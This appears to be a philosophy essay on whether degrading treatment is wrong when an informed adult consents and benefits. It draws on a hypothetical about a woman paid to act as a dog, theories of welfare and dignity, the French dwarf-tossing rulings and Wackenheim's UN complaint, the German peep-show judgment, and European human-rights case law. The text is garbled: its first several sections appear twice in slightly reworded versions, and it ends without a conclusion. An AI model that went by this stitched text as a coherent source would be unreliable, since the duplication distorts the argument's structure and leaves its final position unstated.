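# Dignity, Degradation and Welfare: Is Degrading Treatment Wrong When the Person Consents and Benefits?

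## What is the dispute about?

Degrading treatment treats a person as having a lower standing than they do, as when a guard makes a prisoner bark or a master keeps a slave. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that it is wrong only because of what it does to people's lives, through the pain and fear it causes and the opportunities it takes away. Others hold that it is wrong in itself because it violates human dignity, the worth or standing that people have simply as persons. On that view, degradation would be wrong even if it did no harm, and perhaps even if the person consented and benefited. Ordinary cases do little to settle the dispute because the victims nearly always suffer and rarely consent.

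The dispute is easier to see in a case where nobody suffers and everybody agrees. Ruth is an accountant with a steady job, some savings and no debts. A rich man offers her £20,000 to spend one evening at his house as his dog. She will crawl, eat from a bowl on the floor and come when he whistles, and he will tell her sincerely that she belongs on the floor. He describes the whole evening in advance. She thinks it over for a week, knows that she can refuse or walk out, and accepts. The evening bores her more than it upsets her. She uses the money to take six months of unpaid leave, which are among the best of her life, and she never regrets the bargain. The man enjoys himself, and nobody else ever hears of it.

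The man's sincerity matters because, if the two of them were playing a game with respect on both sides, one could reasonably deny that he degraded her. But he really does treat her as something lower than a person, and she lets him do it for the money. In this test case, an informed adult freely accepts degrading treatment and benefits from it, and the arrangement affects nobody else. Economists would call it a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

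Someone who explains the wrong of degradation by its effects can't point to anyone whose life went worse in Ruth's case. A defender of dignity will reply that degradation can be wrong even when it makes nobody's life worse. The legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy (2007), in *The Elusive Nature of Human Dignity*, illustrates the disagreement with slavery. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, can condemn slavery because rules that allowed it would make people miserable or insecure. Followers of Immanuel Kant condemn it as an affront to each slave, without first asking about the general welfare, and they think the utilitarian has reached the right answer for the wrong reason. This disagreement about reasons hardly affects the verdict on slavery, but it matters in Ruth's case because the utilitarian's reason doesn't apply there. That leaves only the Kantian's reason, if it is a good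 one.

### Is Ruth really better off?

That depends on what it is for a life to go well. Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means. Wealth is the standard example of a mere means, as in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), so the £20,000 does not itself make Ruth's life better, though the six months of leave might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that "good for someone" differs from "morally good". A gift to charity can be morally good, and one can still ask whether giving it was good for the giver. Likewise, even if the man did something morally bad to Ruth, it does not follow that her life went worse. One can also assess welfare either at a moment or over a whole life, so she may have been worse off that evening but better off over her life for having agreed.

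Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their duration and intensity, and on that measure a dull evening followed by a splendid half-year is clearly a net gain. The man's contempt reduces that gain only to the extent that Ruth feels it, so it would not count at all if he hid it completely.

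Many people find this too narrow, and they usually argue from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing that they were unreal. If you would refuse to plug in, you seem to care about more than how life feels from the inside. You could easily go on to think that it matters to Ruth's life whether other people respect her, as well as whether they seem to. Hedonists can reply that we get more pleasure by caring about things other than pleasure, which would explain our reluctance to plug in even if hedonism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism because of this argument alone.

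Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists were drawn to this idea because choices seem to reveal preferences, and Ruth's choice suggests that she preferred to go through with the evening. But a desire can be satisfied or frustrated without the person noticing. If Ruth wants nobody to hold her in contempt, the evening frustrates that desire even if it only bores her, and the question is how strong the desire is compared with her wish for time off. Desires can also rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay a monk because he cannot imagine being a cook or a gardener. Cases like his give desire theorists a reason to count what people would want if they knew the facts, and are one reason the test case specifies an informed adult.

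The remaining theories are objective list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people and don't reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. These theories can change the verdict on Ruth, because if the list includes respect from others or self-respect, she may have lost something of value however she feels about it. She could still be better off on balance, since half a year of freedom may outweigh one evening's disrespect, but she would no longer be better off in every way. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. If Ruth does not care what the man thinks of her, a hybrid theorist may conclude that she has lost nothing.

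I stipulate that Ruth gains on balance, whichever theory of welfare is right. Otherwise, anyone uneasy about the evening could attribute their unease to a hidden cost to her, and the two sides would not be arguing about the same question. A theory of welfare has no moral implications by itself, so someone could think that Ruth made her life worse and still think that the man was free to make the offer.

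## What is the dispute about?

Degrading treatment treats a person as having a lower standing than they have, as when a guard makes a prisoner bark or a master keeps a slave. Almost everybody thinks it is wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that it is wrong only because of what it does to people's lives, through the pain and fear it causes and the chances it takes away. Others hold that it is wrong in itself, because it violates human dignity, the worth or standing that people have simply as persons. On that view, degradation would be wrong even if it did no harm, and perhaps even if the person consented to it and benefited from it. Ordinary cases do little to settle the dispute, because the victims nearly always suffer and hardly ever consent.

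It helps to have a case in which nobody suffers and everybody agrees. Ruth is an accountant with a steady job, some savings and no debts. A rich man offers her £20,000 to spend one evening at his house as his dog. She will crawl, eat from a bowl on the floor and come when he whistles, and he will sincerely tell her that she belongs on the floor. He describes the whole evening in advance. She thinks it over for a week, knows that she can refuse or walk out, and accepts. The evening bores her more than it upsets her. She spends the money on six months of unpaid leave, which are among the best of her life, and she never regrets the bargain. The man enjoys himself, and nobody else ever hears about the evening.

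The man's sincerity matters because, if the two of them were playing a game with mutual respect, one could reasonably deny that he degraded her at all. But he really does treat her as something lower than a person, and she lets him do it for the money. This is the test case, in which an informed adult freely accepts degrading treatment and benefits from it, and the arrangement affects nobody else. Economists would call it a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

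Some people explain the wrong of degradation by its effects, but in Ruth's case no one's life went worse. Defenders of dignity reply that the wrong never depended on that. The legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy (2007), in *The Elusive Nature of Human Dignity*, illustrates the disagreement with slavery. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, can condemn slavery because rules that allowed it would leave people insecure. Followers of Immanuel Kant condemn it as an affront to each slave, without first asking about the general welfare, and they think the utilitarian has reached the right answer for the wrong reason. The disagreement about reasons hardly affects the verdict on slavery, but it does affect the verdict on Ruth's case, where the utilitarian's reason doesn't apply and any objection has to rest on the Kantian's, which may not be a good one.

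### Is Ruth really better off?

That depends on what it means for a life to go well. Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Wealth is the standard example of a mere means, as in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), so the £20,000 does not itself make Ruth's life better, though the six months of leave might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also distinguishes "good for someone" from "morally good". A gift to charity can be morally good even if it is unclear whether giving it was good for the giver. Similarly, even if the man did something morally bad to Ruth, it does not follow that her life went worse. One can also assess welfare either at a moment or over a whole life, so she may have been worse off that evening but better off over her whole life for having agreed to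 it.

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their duration and intensity, and on that measure a dull evening followed by a splendid half-year is clearly a net gain. The man's contempt reduces Ruth's welfare only so far as she feels it, so it would not reduce her welfare at all if he had hidden it completely.

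Many people find hedonism too narrow, and they usually cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing that they were unreal. If you would refuse to plug in, you seem to care about more than how life feels from the inside. You might then also think it matters to Ruth's life whether other people respect her, as well as whether they seem to. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure by caring about things other than pleasure, which would explain the reluctance to plug in without showing that hedonism is false.

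Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists took to this idea because choices seem to reveal preferences, and Ruth chose this treatment. But a desire can be satisfied or frustrated without the person noticing. If Ruth wants nobody to hold her in contempt, the evening frustrates that desire even if it only bores her, and its strength has to be weighed against her wish for time off. Desires can also rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Because of cases like his, desire theorists have reason to count what people would want if they knew the facts. Such cases are also one reason to stipulate that Ruth is well informed.

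The remaining family consists of objective list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people and don't reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. These theories can change the verdict on Ruth, because if the list includes self-respect or respect from others, she may have lost something of value however she feels about it. She could still be better off on balance, since half a year of freedom may outweigh one evening's disrespect, but she would not be better off in every way. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. On that view, Ruth may have lost nothing if she does not care what the man thinks of her.

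We must therefore stipulate that Ruth gains on balance in the test case, whichever theory of welfare is right. Otherwise anyone uneasy about the evening could attribute that unease to a hidden harm to her, and the two sides would not address the same question. A theory of welfare also has no direct moral implications. One could hold that Ruth made her own life worse and still think the man was free to make the offer.

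### Welfarism and consequentialism

Welfarism is the view that only effects on welfare matter morally at the most fundamental level. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of outcomes. Utilitarians accept both, which is probably why people confuse them, but one can accept either without the other.

A consequentialist may count things besides welfare as good or bad. G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* mentions others who add fairness, desert or the fulfilment of rights. *Non-consequentialist utilitarianism*, a 2014 article in the journal *Ethics and Economics*, denies that utilitarianism is a kind of consequentialism, on the ground that a high level of utility may not always be good. So a consequentialist could count degradation as bad in itself. The evening would then contain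 something bad although nobody is worse off, and the question would be whether Ruth's gain outweighs it. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* describes a moderate pluralism about nature, on which environmental values count in themselves but well-being counts for more. On a similarly moderate view about degradation, Ruth could probably have her six months.

Conversely, a welfarist may reject consequentialism. She might argue that rights matter only because they protect goods like freedom or prevent evils like torture, but that nobody may override one person's rights to increase total welfare. She would forbid degrading an unwilling man to amuse a crowd of any size, but would have no obvious objection in Ruth's case. Many familiar objections to utilitarianism concern sacrificing one person for others. Ruth's case involves no such sacrifice, so it bears primarily on welfarism.

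### What "dignity" means

The word "dignity" has several senses. The philosopher Michael Rosen's *Dignity: Its History and Meaning* (2012) distinguishes four strands, which a review in Public Discourse (2012) lists as status, intrinsic value, dignified manner and respectfulness.

In its old sense, dignity means status, or rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word was not consistently used for a worth shared by all people until about 1830–1850, and Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 still explained it as a "rank of elevation". People differ in rank, as a duke does from his gardener. Dignity can also mean inner worth, which everyone has equally and nobody has to earn. Kant contrasted this worth with price, which only replaceable things have. Jeremy Waldron tries to join the two senses, arguing that human dignity is the old high rank, now extended to everybody.

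Dignified bearing is a matter of composure. *Dignity*, a review by the philosopher Stephen Darwall in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, retells Rosen's example of the Greek statue of Laocoön, who keeps his self-command while sea serpents kill him. A person can have the dignity of rank without dignified bearing. *Is Human Dignity the Ground of Human Rights?* gives the example of a mayor who has dignity through his office but behaves without it. Finally, respectful treatment is what people mean when they ask a hospital to treat patients "with dignity". Rosen makes it a separate category, though most theorists see it as the proper response to dignity in one of the other senses.

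Whether Ruth lost her dignity depends on what dignity means. Her rank at work is untouched. Her bearing may have been excellent if she crawled about with private amusement, though crawling may be undignified however one does it. In *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct*, Baertschi (2014) argues that human dignity depends on what we are, so others can violate it but never remove it. On this view her inner worth is intact, but other theorists think that people can destroy human dignity. It is hard to deny that the man failed to treat her with dignity. He can have violated her dignity even if she kept it, and the dispute is about the violation.

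Both sides can appeal to dignity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity*, people use it to support both strict prohibitions and the empowerment of individuals. Ruth could say that respecting her dignity means letting her make her own bargains.

### Degradation, harm, humiliation and offence

To harm someone is to lower their welfare, and many harmful wrongs degrade nobody. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, gives the example of Sheila, who leaves work to find that a thief has taken her bicycle. The thief has wronged her, but few people would call the theft an attack on her human dignity. Etinson then compares two killings. In one, a frightened robber shoots a man in the chest during a struggle; in the other, the robbers make him kneel and execute him. The man dies in both cases, but only the execution looks plainly degrading. Being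 made to kneel adds some moments of terror, but that extra suffering hardly seems to account for the whole difference.

Humiliation means being made to feel lowered, or being lowered in the eyes of others. The Philosophers' Magazine's *From Dignity to Degradation* argues that humiliation is neither necessary nor sufficient for degradation. A drunk who swaggers and belches down the street may degrade himself while enjoying himself, and a man who fails an easy quiz question may feel humiliated though no one has degraded him. Usage varies. Etinson draws no distinction between the two words. The European Court of Human Rights has tended to explain degrading treatment as treatment that grossly humiliates or debases, whereas England's High Court held in 2005 that treatment can degrade a patient who is unaware of it. Distinguishing the terms lets us ask whether Ruth could have been degraded even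 though she felt no humiliation and had no audience.

Offence is a reaction, and it can be mistaken. A person may take a harmless joke as an insult, or fail to notice a real insult. People who hear Ruth's story may be offended, but their offence is at most evidence of a wrong. It cannot be what made the evening wrong, since nobody was there to take offence at the time.

### Three claims of independence

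Defenders of dignity often say that its demands are independent of welfare. They may mean any of three things:

1. Independence from welfare: degrading someone can be wrong although it lowers nobody's welfare.
2. Independence from consent: it can be wrong although the person gave valid consent, that is, agreement informed, competent and free enough to release others from a duty in the ordinary way.
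3. The constraint claim: there is a moral bar on degrading people which holds even when crossing it would produce a better outcome.

One can accept independence from welfare without accepting independence from consent. A surgeon who mocks an unconscious patient may do wrong without making the patient's life any worse, but the mockery may be wrong only because the patient never agreed to it. On that view, Ruth's consent means the man did nothing wrong. Someone else might accept independence from consent on welfarist grounds, because they think it is wrong to help people damage their own lives even when they ask. That view gives no reason to object to Ruth's evening, which did her good.

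Anyone who holds that degrading treatment is wrong regardless of consent must explain why consent doesn't make it permissible, as consent usually does. In his review of Rosen, Darwall treats consent as one of the powers that come with having a right. On this view, someone with a right against torture may be able to permit acts that would be torture without her permission. If an ordinary right protects Ruth from degradation, it seems she can waive it. A defender of dignity therefore has to say that the man's duty is of another kind. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, distinguishes consent-sensitive duties that one person owes another from consent-insensitive ones, so the theory has room for such a duty, but it remains to be shown whether the duty not to degrade is one.

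The consequentialist is the natural opponent of the constraint claim. Cummiskey (2020), in *Consequentialism*, reports the standard worry that if acting rightly means promoting the good, no action is ruled out in principle. Adding degradation to the list of bad outcomes does not remove the worry. Suppose a surgeon could save five victims of attempted murder by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Even if killings count as especially bad outcomes, operating would reduce their number, yet most people still think she must not operate. They want her to honour life in her own conduct, which is different from promoting it.

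Ruth's case alone cannot show whether there is a constraint against degradation. Someone who treats degradation as a very great loss might also condemn the man when the sum is £20,000, and would disagree with a believer in constraints only when the benefit to Ruth was larger. Someone who ranks degradation as worse than every other kind of loss would think no amount of money could justify it, but would still allow one degradation to prevent two. Only a case in which the man must degrade Ruth to stop two other people from being degraded would distinguish that view from a constraint. Some consequentialists would try to condemn the man even in that case, by letting each agent count their own wrongdoing as worse than other people's. Constraints also need not be absolute, and may allow exceptions in extreme emergencies.

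### Wrong, wronging and forbidding

The claim that the man wronged Ruth is stronger than the claim that he acted wrongly. Wronging someone means violating a duty owed to that person in particular. Joel Feinberg illustrated the difference with Nowheresville, an imaginary place where people recognise moral duties but nobody can claim anything as a right. According to Darwall in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, its citizens could accept a duty not to torture without thinking that they owed this to their potential victims. A critic of Ruth's evening could similarly say that the man acted wrongly because he was cruel, or because he showed contempt for humanity at large, but that Ruth herself has no complaint. That position is easier to defend than the claim that he wronged her, which implies that he owes her something even though she agreed to everything and would do it again.

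Whether anyone may forbid the arrangement is a further question. A liberal may think the man behaved disgracefully and still deny that the police should interfere in what he does at home. A utilitarian who sees nothing wrong with this evening may still support a law against such contracts, because most people who received similar offers would be poorer and less free than Ruth. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a local ban on dwarf-tossing on grounds of human dignity, despite the objections of a performer who wanted the work. One could agree with the court that the spectacle violated dignity and still think the performer should have been allowed to keep his job.

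## What happened when France banned a job that the performer wanted?

Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, began letting discotheque customers throw him in July 1991, when he was 24. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the decision that ended his legal campaign, records his account of the work. He wore protective gear, and customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed at shows organised by a company called Fun-Productions. Patrick Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, adds that the gear imitated an American footballer's, that the customers were more or less drunk and picked him up by a handle like a suitcase, and that the French record for a throw was 3.30 metres.

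Before he found this job, Wackenheim had been unemployed and lonely. The company paid him 20,000 francs a month, roughly £2,000 at the time, and he said the job gave him real ambitions for the first time in his life. He gave about sixty performances before the bans stopped him, according to Goarzin's *Can I launch a willing dwarf?*, a short account of a lecture on the case by the philosopher Guillaume Durand.

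### Two courts side with the performer

On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a show due to take place that day at a local club. A month later the Interior Ministry issued a circular recommending such bans everywhere, citing the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that prohibits degrading treatment. In January 1992 the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another show. Wackenheim and the company challenged both mayors and won both times, though for different reasons.

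French mayors have a general power to protect public order, which lawyers traditionally understood as safety, calm and public health. In February 1992 the administrative court in Versailles found that the show in Morsang threatened none of these. Some prominent people had condemned it, but that did not mean a disturbance would follow. The court held that a mayor could not ban the show without some special local circumstance, even if the show was degrading, so it never had to decide whether it was. When the court in Marseille heard the Aix case that October, it held that the show did not violate human dignity.

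Each court awarded 10,000 francs in compensation. After the first victory, the Los Angeles Times' *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support* reported that his agents said he would be back at work the following month.

### The Conseil d'État gives his consent no weight

Both towns appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which reversed both judgments on 27 October 1995. *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995) held that a mayor may act to prevent breaches of public order, and that respect for human dignity is part of public order. The court found that dwarf-tossing violates dignity by its very purpose, because it uses a person with a physical disability, presented as such, as a projectile. A mayor may therefore ban it whatever the local circumstances, even if the organisers take safety precautions and the performer takes part freely and for pay. The performer's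 freedom to work did not make the ban unlawful, because only a ban could prevent the breach.

The ruling allowed mayors to ban the shows but did not require them to. It is still famous in France, where the town of Morsang-sur-Orge marked the ruling's thirtieth anniversary with a week of events on respect for human dignity (Morsang-sur-Orge, 2025).

The judges did not explain why consent made no difference. The fullest explanation comes from Frydman, the case's government commissioner, a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the others decide. He thought the audience came to see someone throw a human being violently and without regard for him, rather than to see how far a weight would travel. He also thought they wanted the person thrown to have dwarfism, as the company's advertising showed. Frydman took this to express a feeling, unconscious in most spectators, that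 some people are second-rate human beings who may be treated accordingly. It mattered to him that the customers did the throwing themselves, and he refused to compare the show to a circus act in which a performer is shot from a cannon.

Frydman admitted that Wackenheim's side of the story was morally embarrassing. The Interior Minister had helped to cost him his job and could hardly offer him another, since the police, for one, had a minimum height. But he called Wackenheim's consent "legally indifferent" and gave several reasons:

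- Dignity is an absolute concept, so it cannot depend on what each person happens to think of their own.
- The criminal law still punishes violence when the victim has submitted to it deliberately.
- The state may protect people from themselves, as it does when it makes drivers wear seat belts.
- One man's advantage should not outweigh the humiliation of a whole community.
- Payment makes matters worse if anything, because dignity must stay outside commerce.

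The comparisons with violence and seat belts are weaker than they look. Assaults and car crashes injure people, so concern for welfare alone can explain why the law might override consent in those cases. Frydman did not rest his case on injury. He noted that the falls might be especially dangerous for someone with dwarfism, but said that neither town had made this argument, and he doubted that safety was the real reason for either ban. If the objection to dwarf-tossing is not that it hurts the performer, comparing the bans to laws that prevent injury doesn't justify overriding his consent. The appeal to the community gives a reason to stop the show that concerns other people rather than the performer.

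The remaining claims, that dignity is absolute and that it must not be for sale, do apply to Ruth. On Frydman's view, the £20,000 could not help to justify her evening as a dog, and probably made it worse. Oddly, this implies that the rich man would have treated her better, in one respect, by paying her nothing. A believer in dignity might accept this and say that payment is a further insult because it implies that her standing has a price. But the claim that dignity is absolute mostly restates the conclusion. Even if a person's worth is absolute, in the sense that nobody can lose it, we still need to know which acts show disrespect for it and whether consent can change that.

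### What the UN committee decided

Wackenheim next complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which declared his complaint inadmissible in October 1996. The following month he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said that the ban itself offended his dignity, since there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and "dignity consists in having a job". He was out of work by then because the company had given up the shows after the 1995 ruling and nobody else would organise them.

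The Committee rejected all his claims except discrimination before considering the merits. He had never raised his claim about private life in the French courts, and he had offered no facts to support his claim about liberty. His real grievance was the loss of his work, but France pointed out that the Covenant does not protect freedom of employment.

In July 2002 the UN Human Rights Committee rejected that claim too. It held that a difference in treatment is not discrimination if it has objective and reasonable grounds. The ban applied only to people with dwarfism because they were "the only persons capable of being thrown". The Committee also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, and that the considerations of dignity involved were compatible with the Covenant's aims. France's tolerance of other activities it might have banned on similar grounds did not make this ban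 discriminatory.

The Committee accepted that a state may appeal to dignity when it restricts a show like this one. It did not define dignity or explain why Wackenheim's consent failed to answer the objection, so the decision falls short of endorsing the French view of dignity, though people often cite it as if it did. One could agree with the Committee's finding on discrimination and still think the mayor made a mistake.

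The Committee's explanation of the difference in treatment also fits badly with Frydman's. The Committee thought that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because only they could physically be thrown. Frydman thought that their low weight was only a small part of why they were chosen, and that the promoters were selling the sight of a disabled body. His explanation better shows why the act might be degrading, and it would also have given the Committee a better reason to reject the complaint.

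### The German peep-show judgment

Germany's Federal Administrative Court had faced a similar problem in 1981, when it had to decide whether peep shows offended against good morals. German trade law lets the authorities refuse a licence for shows that do. Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich (2013) set out the court's reasoning in *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer for law students. A woman displayed herself to paying customers, who watched from separate booths where she could not see them. The court held that the organiser was marketing her as a depersonalised thing for the customers' sexual stimulation, which violated her dignity. It held that her agreement did not remove the violation, because dignity is an objective value that the individual cannot waive.

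German law nevertheless tolerated striptease and prostitution. Grupp and colleagues defend the distinction by pointing out that striptease is a kind of dance and lacks the "vending-machine effect" of the booths. A prostitute chooses her clients and can influence what happens, so she remains an acting subject. The woman in the peep show has agreed to the job but has no such control over each encounter. On this account, a person's choices affect whether she is degraded, but agreeing to the job beforehand does not settle the question. Wackenheim, who let a line of drunken strangers pick him up, resembles the woman in the peep show. Ruth knows her client and can walk out at any moment, so by this test her case is closer to prostitution, and a German judge might have objected to it less than to a peep show.

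France and Germany disagreed about which shows violate dignity. Frydman reassured his colleagues that their ruling would not lead to censorship, because erotic and pornographic shows, however indelicate, did not strictly speaking violate human dignity. Fourteen years earlier, the German judges had concluded that one kind of erotic show did.

### Objections to the rulings

Critics in both countries have accused the courts of enforcing morality under another name. Wackenheim's lawyer asked the UN committee whether mayors would now become "censors of public morality". The legal scholar Frédéric Mégret (2024), in *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, makes a similar complaint and notes that the French judges never explained how the shows would disturb public order. Frydman did not claim that they would, and argued openly that public morality was already part of public order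 and that respect for dignity was part of public morality. He conceded that ideas of dignity change, citing a 1924 ruling that let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene", but answered that dignity is a narrower idea than decency and that judges could strike down abuses. This is only partly reassuring, since the judges in the boxing case sided with the mayor.

A more philosophical objection is that nobody made clear whose dignity was at stake. Goarzin quotes Durand as saying that the answer is "far from clear", and Mégret goes through the possibilities. If it was Wackenheim's own dignity, the courts were defending it against his stated wishes. If it was the dignity of people with dwarfism in general, the state was holding him responsible for a group he may not have identified with. It was also treating him as above all a person with dwarfism, which is what it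 objected to the club doing. If it was the dignity of humanity, it becomes hard to distinguish an injury to the human race from the shock of respectable society. Frydman also wondered whether the spectators were degrading themselves as much as they degraded Wackenheim. Only the complaint about Wackenheim's own dignity implies that the customers wronged him.

German critics have focused on the first possibility. Grupp and colleagues quote the objection that it is paternalistic to tell people how to respect their own dignity, since dignity includes autonomy. They reply that the state can defend dignity as a value for everyone, for instance by resisting the treatment of women in general as objects for sale. But this reply does not explain what was wrong with treating this particular woman this way. Not all German judges have agreed with the 1981 reasoning either. In the later "Café Pssst" case,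 which Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin summarises for its students, a Berlin administrative court denied that dignity could justify intervening against prostitutes who had chosen their work for themselves.

One can also question whether Wackenheim was merely a projectile. *Verdighet og selvbestemmelse* (Arntzen, 2019) illustrates Kant's contrast between things and persons with a billiard ball, which moves only because something else moves it, whereas a person acts for their own ends. Wackenheim was rather like the ball while in mid-air, but he was there because he had decided to earn a living that way, and he fought for eleven years to continue. The courts focused on the throw rather than the career he was defending, and it is not obvious that the throw alone should determine whether others treated him as a thing.

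In interviews some twenty years after the ban, which Mégret collects, Wackenheim said that the authorities had taken away his trade and given him nothing in return, and that what he found degrading was having no work. The actress Mimie Mathy, who also has dwarfism and had campaigned against the shows, replied that there were other ways to get by than being ridiculous. Wackenheim's complaint is a strong one against a government that banned his job and offered no other, but it is weaker as a defence of the shows, because unemployment and dwarf-tossing might both be degrading, and a person may reasonably accept one indignity to escape another.

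### How the case differs from Ruth's

Wackenheim wanted the work, gained from it and still resented the ban decades later. His case shows that people really do make such bargains, and that overriding their consent in the name of dignity can leave them worse off. But the rulings cannot show that degradation is wrong apart from its effects, because the case differs from Ruth's in ways that give even a welfarist reasons to object:

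- The show was public. Spectators might have learned to treat other people with contempt, whereas nobody watched Ruth or ever heard about her evening.
- There was some physical risk. The suit and the air bed reduced it, but a bad fall could have injured him, and Ruth risked nothing of the kind.
- Jobs were scarce. Wackenheim said that he had no other way to earn a living, so one can doubt how free his choice was without questioning his competence. Ruth had a steady job and savings, and could have refused at no cost.
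- Other people with dwarfism may have suffered. France's national association of people of short stature condemned the shows, and its American counterpart said that they undermined the esteem its members were trying to win. If strangers treated them worse because of what they had seen in a discotheque, Wackenheim's gain came partly at their expense, and the arrangement was not a Pareto improvement.

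## What makes treatment degrading?

Most people would say at once that the rich man degraded Ruth, just as the French judges thought that the customers degraded Wackenheim. It is harder to say what makes such treatment degrading. The answer matters because on some explanations Ruth's agreement could mean that he never degraded her, while on others he degraded her even though she agreed. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in the victim's rank, the social meaning of the act, and the injury to the victim's sense of self.

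### Treating someone below their rank

Jeremy Waldron, who thinks of human dignity as a rank, starts from the dictionary. To degrade someone, as Waldron (2010), in *Inhuman and Degrading Treatment*, reads the Oxford English Dictionary, is to treat them as if they had a lower rank than they do. One can degrade a queen by treating her like an ordinary lady, or a professor by treating him like a graduate student. In the film *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, a captured British colonel suffers a great deal rather than let his officers do manual labour, which he thinks is beneath them. Human rights law has no interest in military rank. The rank that counts is the noble one that Waldron thinks everyone now shares, and he describes four kinds of treatment that fall below it:

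- Bestialization is treating people like animals, for instance by herding them or by acting as if they had no language or reason.
- Instrumentalization is using a person as a mere object for one's own purposes.
- Infantilization is treating an adult like a small child, as when guards leave a prisoner no choice but to soil his clothes.
- Demonization is treating an enemy or a criminal as nothing more than an embodiment of evil.

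Ruth's evening is almost a textbook case of bestialization. Waldron adds that treatment can be degrading even if the victim consents to it or welcomes it. But his only support is a footnote citing the French decision on dwarf-tossing, and the judges never explained why consent made no difference.

Ordinary ranks suggest that consent often keeps treatment from being degrading. Etinson (2019), in *On ‘aristocratic’ dignity*, defends the idea of dignity as rank, but he notes that people must address a president formally "unless otherwise permitted". A president who asks an old friend to use her first name suffers no indignity when he does. If everyone now has a noble's rank, perhaps everyone can also waive the formalities, as a noble could. Waldron could reply that a person has no right to waive some of the respect attached to their rank. A judge should not let litigants scream abuse at her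 in court, even if she doesn't mind, because they owe the respect to the court. But the judge has to insist on respect because other people rely on the court, and it is unclear whether anyone relies on Ruth in the same way.

A better reply is that a friend's informality was never contemptuous. If the president let a stranger spit in her face for money, her permission could remove the breach of etiquette, but the spitting would still be contemptuous.

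The benefit to Ruth doesn't make the treatment less degrading, though Waldron discusses a case where a good reason does have this effect. European case law treats shackling a prisoner as degrading unless the shackles stop him from hurting himself or others. Waldron says this justification removes the degradation. The degradation remains when interrogators humiliate a detainee to make him talk, even if they hope to prevent an attack, because they chose the method for its degrading effect. Ruth's case is closer to the interrogation because the man is paying for the degradation itself. Her six months of leave may still be a good reason to put up with it.

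### Does the victim have to feel humiliated?

Ruth was mostly bored, so if degradation requires a feeling of humiliation, she may not have been degraded. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The European Court of Human Rights has often described degrading treatment as treatment that arouses feelings of fear, anguish and inferiority capable of humiliating the victim. The treatment must also reach a minimum level of severity, which depends on factors such as its duration, its physical and mental effects, and the victim's age, sex and health. This makes the law sound like a scale of suffering, with degrading treatment at the bottom and torture at the top.

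*Bouyid v. Belgium* fits that scale badly. A police officer slapped a person in custody once in the face, and the Court held that this was degrading although it caused no serious physical or mental suffering. *'Conversion Therapy' As Degrading Treatment* (Trispiotis and Purshouse, 2021), a legal article about attempts to change people's sexuality or gender identity, sets out the Court's reasons. People in custody are vulnerable and the authorities have a duty to protect them, so any force that is not strictly necessary diminishes their dignity. A slap in the face also attacks the part of the body through which people express their individuality and communicate. The Court has ruled similarly on strip searches meant to humiliate and on a punishment that forced a soldier to parade naked in front of others.

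Trispiotis and Purshouse conclude that treatment can be degrading even if the victim does not feel humiliated. If the person in custody had thought he deserved the slap, it would still have degraded him. The wrongdoer does not have to intend the degradation either. In another case, *Gäfgen*, police officers threatened to torture a man because they hoped to save a child's life, and the Court held that their motive made no difference.

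The Philosophers' Magazine gives more weight to how the victim responds, and suggests that tormentors arguably fail to degrade people who endure agony with composure and detachment. One could argue in the same way that Ruth's boredom protected her, but this would mean that the bravest victims had the least to complain about. Etinson avoids that result with a distinction he takes from Pablo Gilabert. Status dignity is the standing that makes it wrong to torture or enslave a person, and nobody can lose it. Condition dignity is the state of living, behaving and being treated as that standing requires. A composed prisoner keeps his dignified bearing, but his torturers still treat him as nobody with his status should be treated. Similarly, Ruth's boredom may show that she coped well with the man's treatment, but the treatment could still have been degrading.

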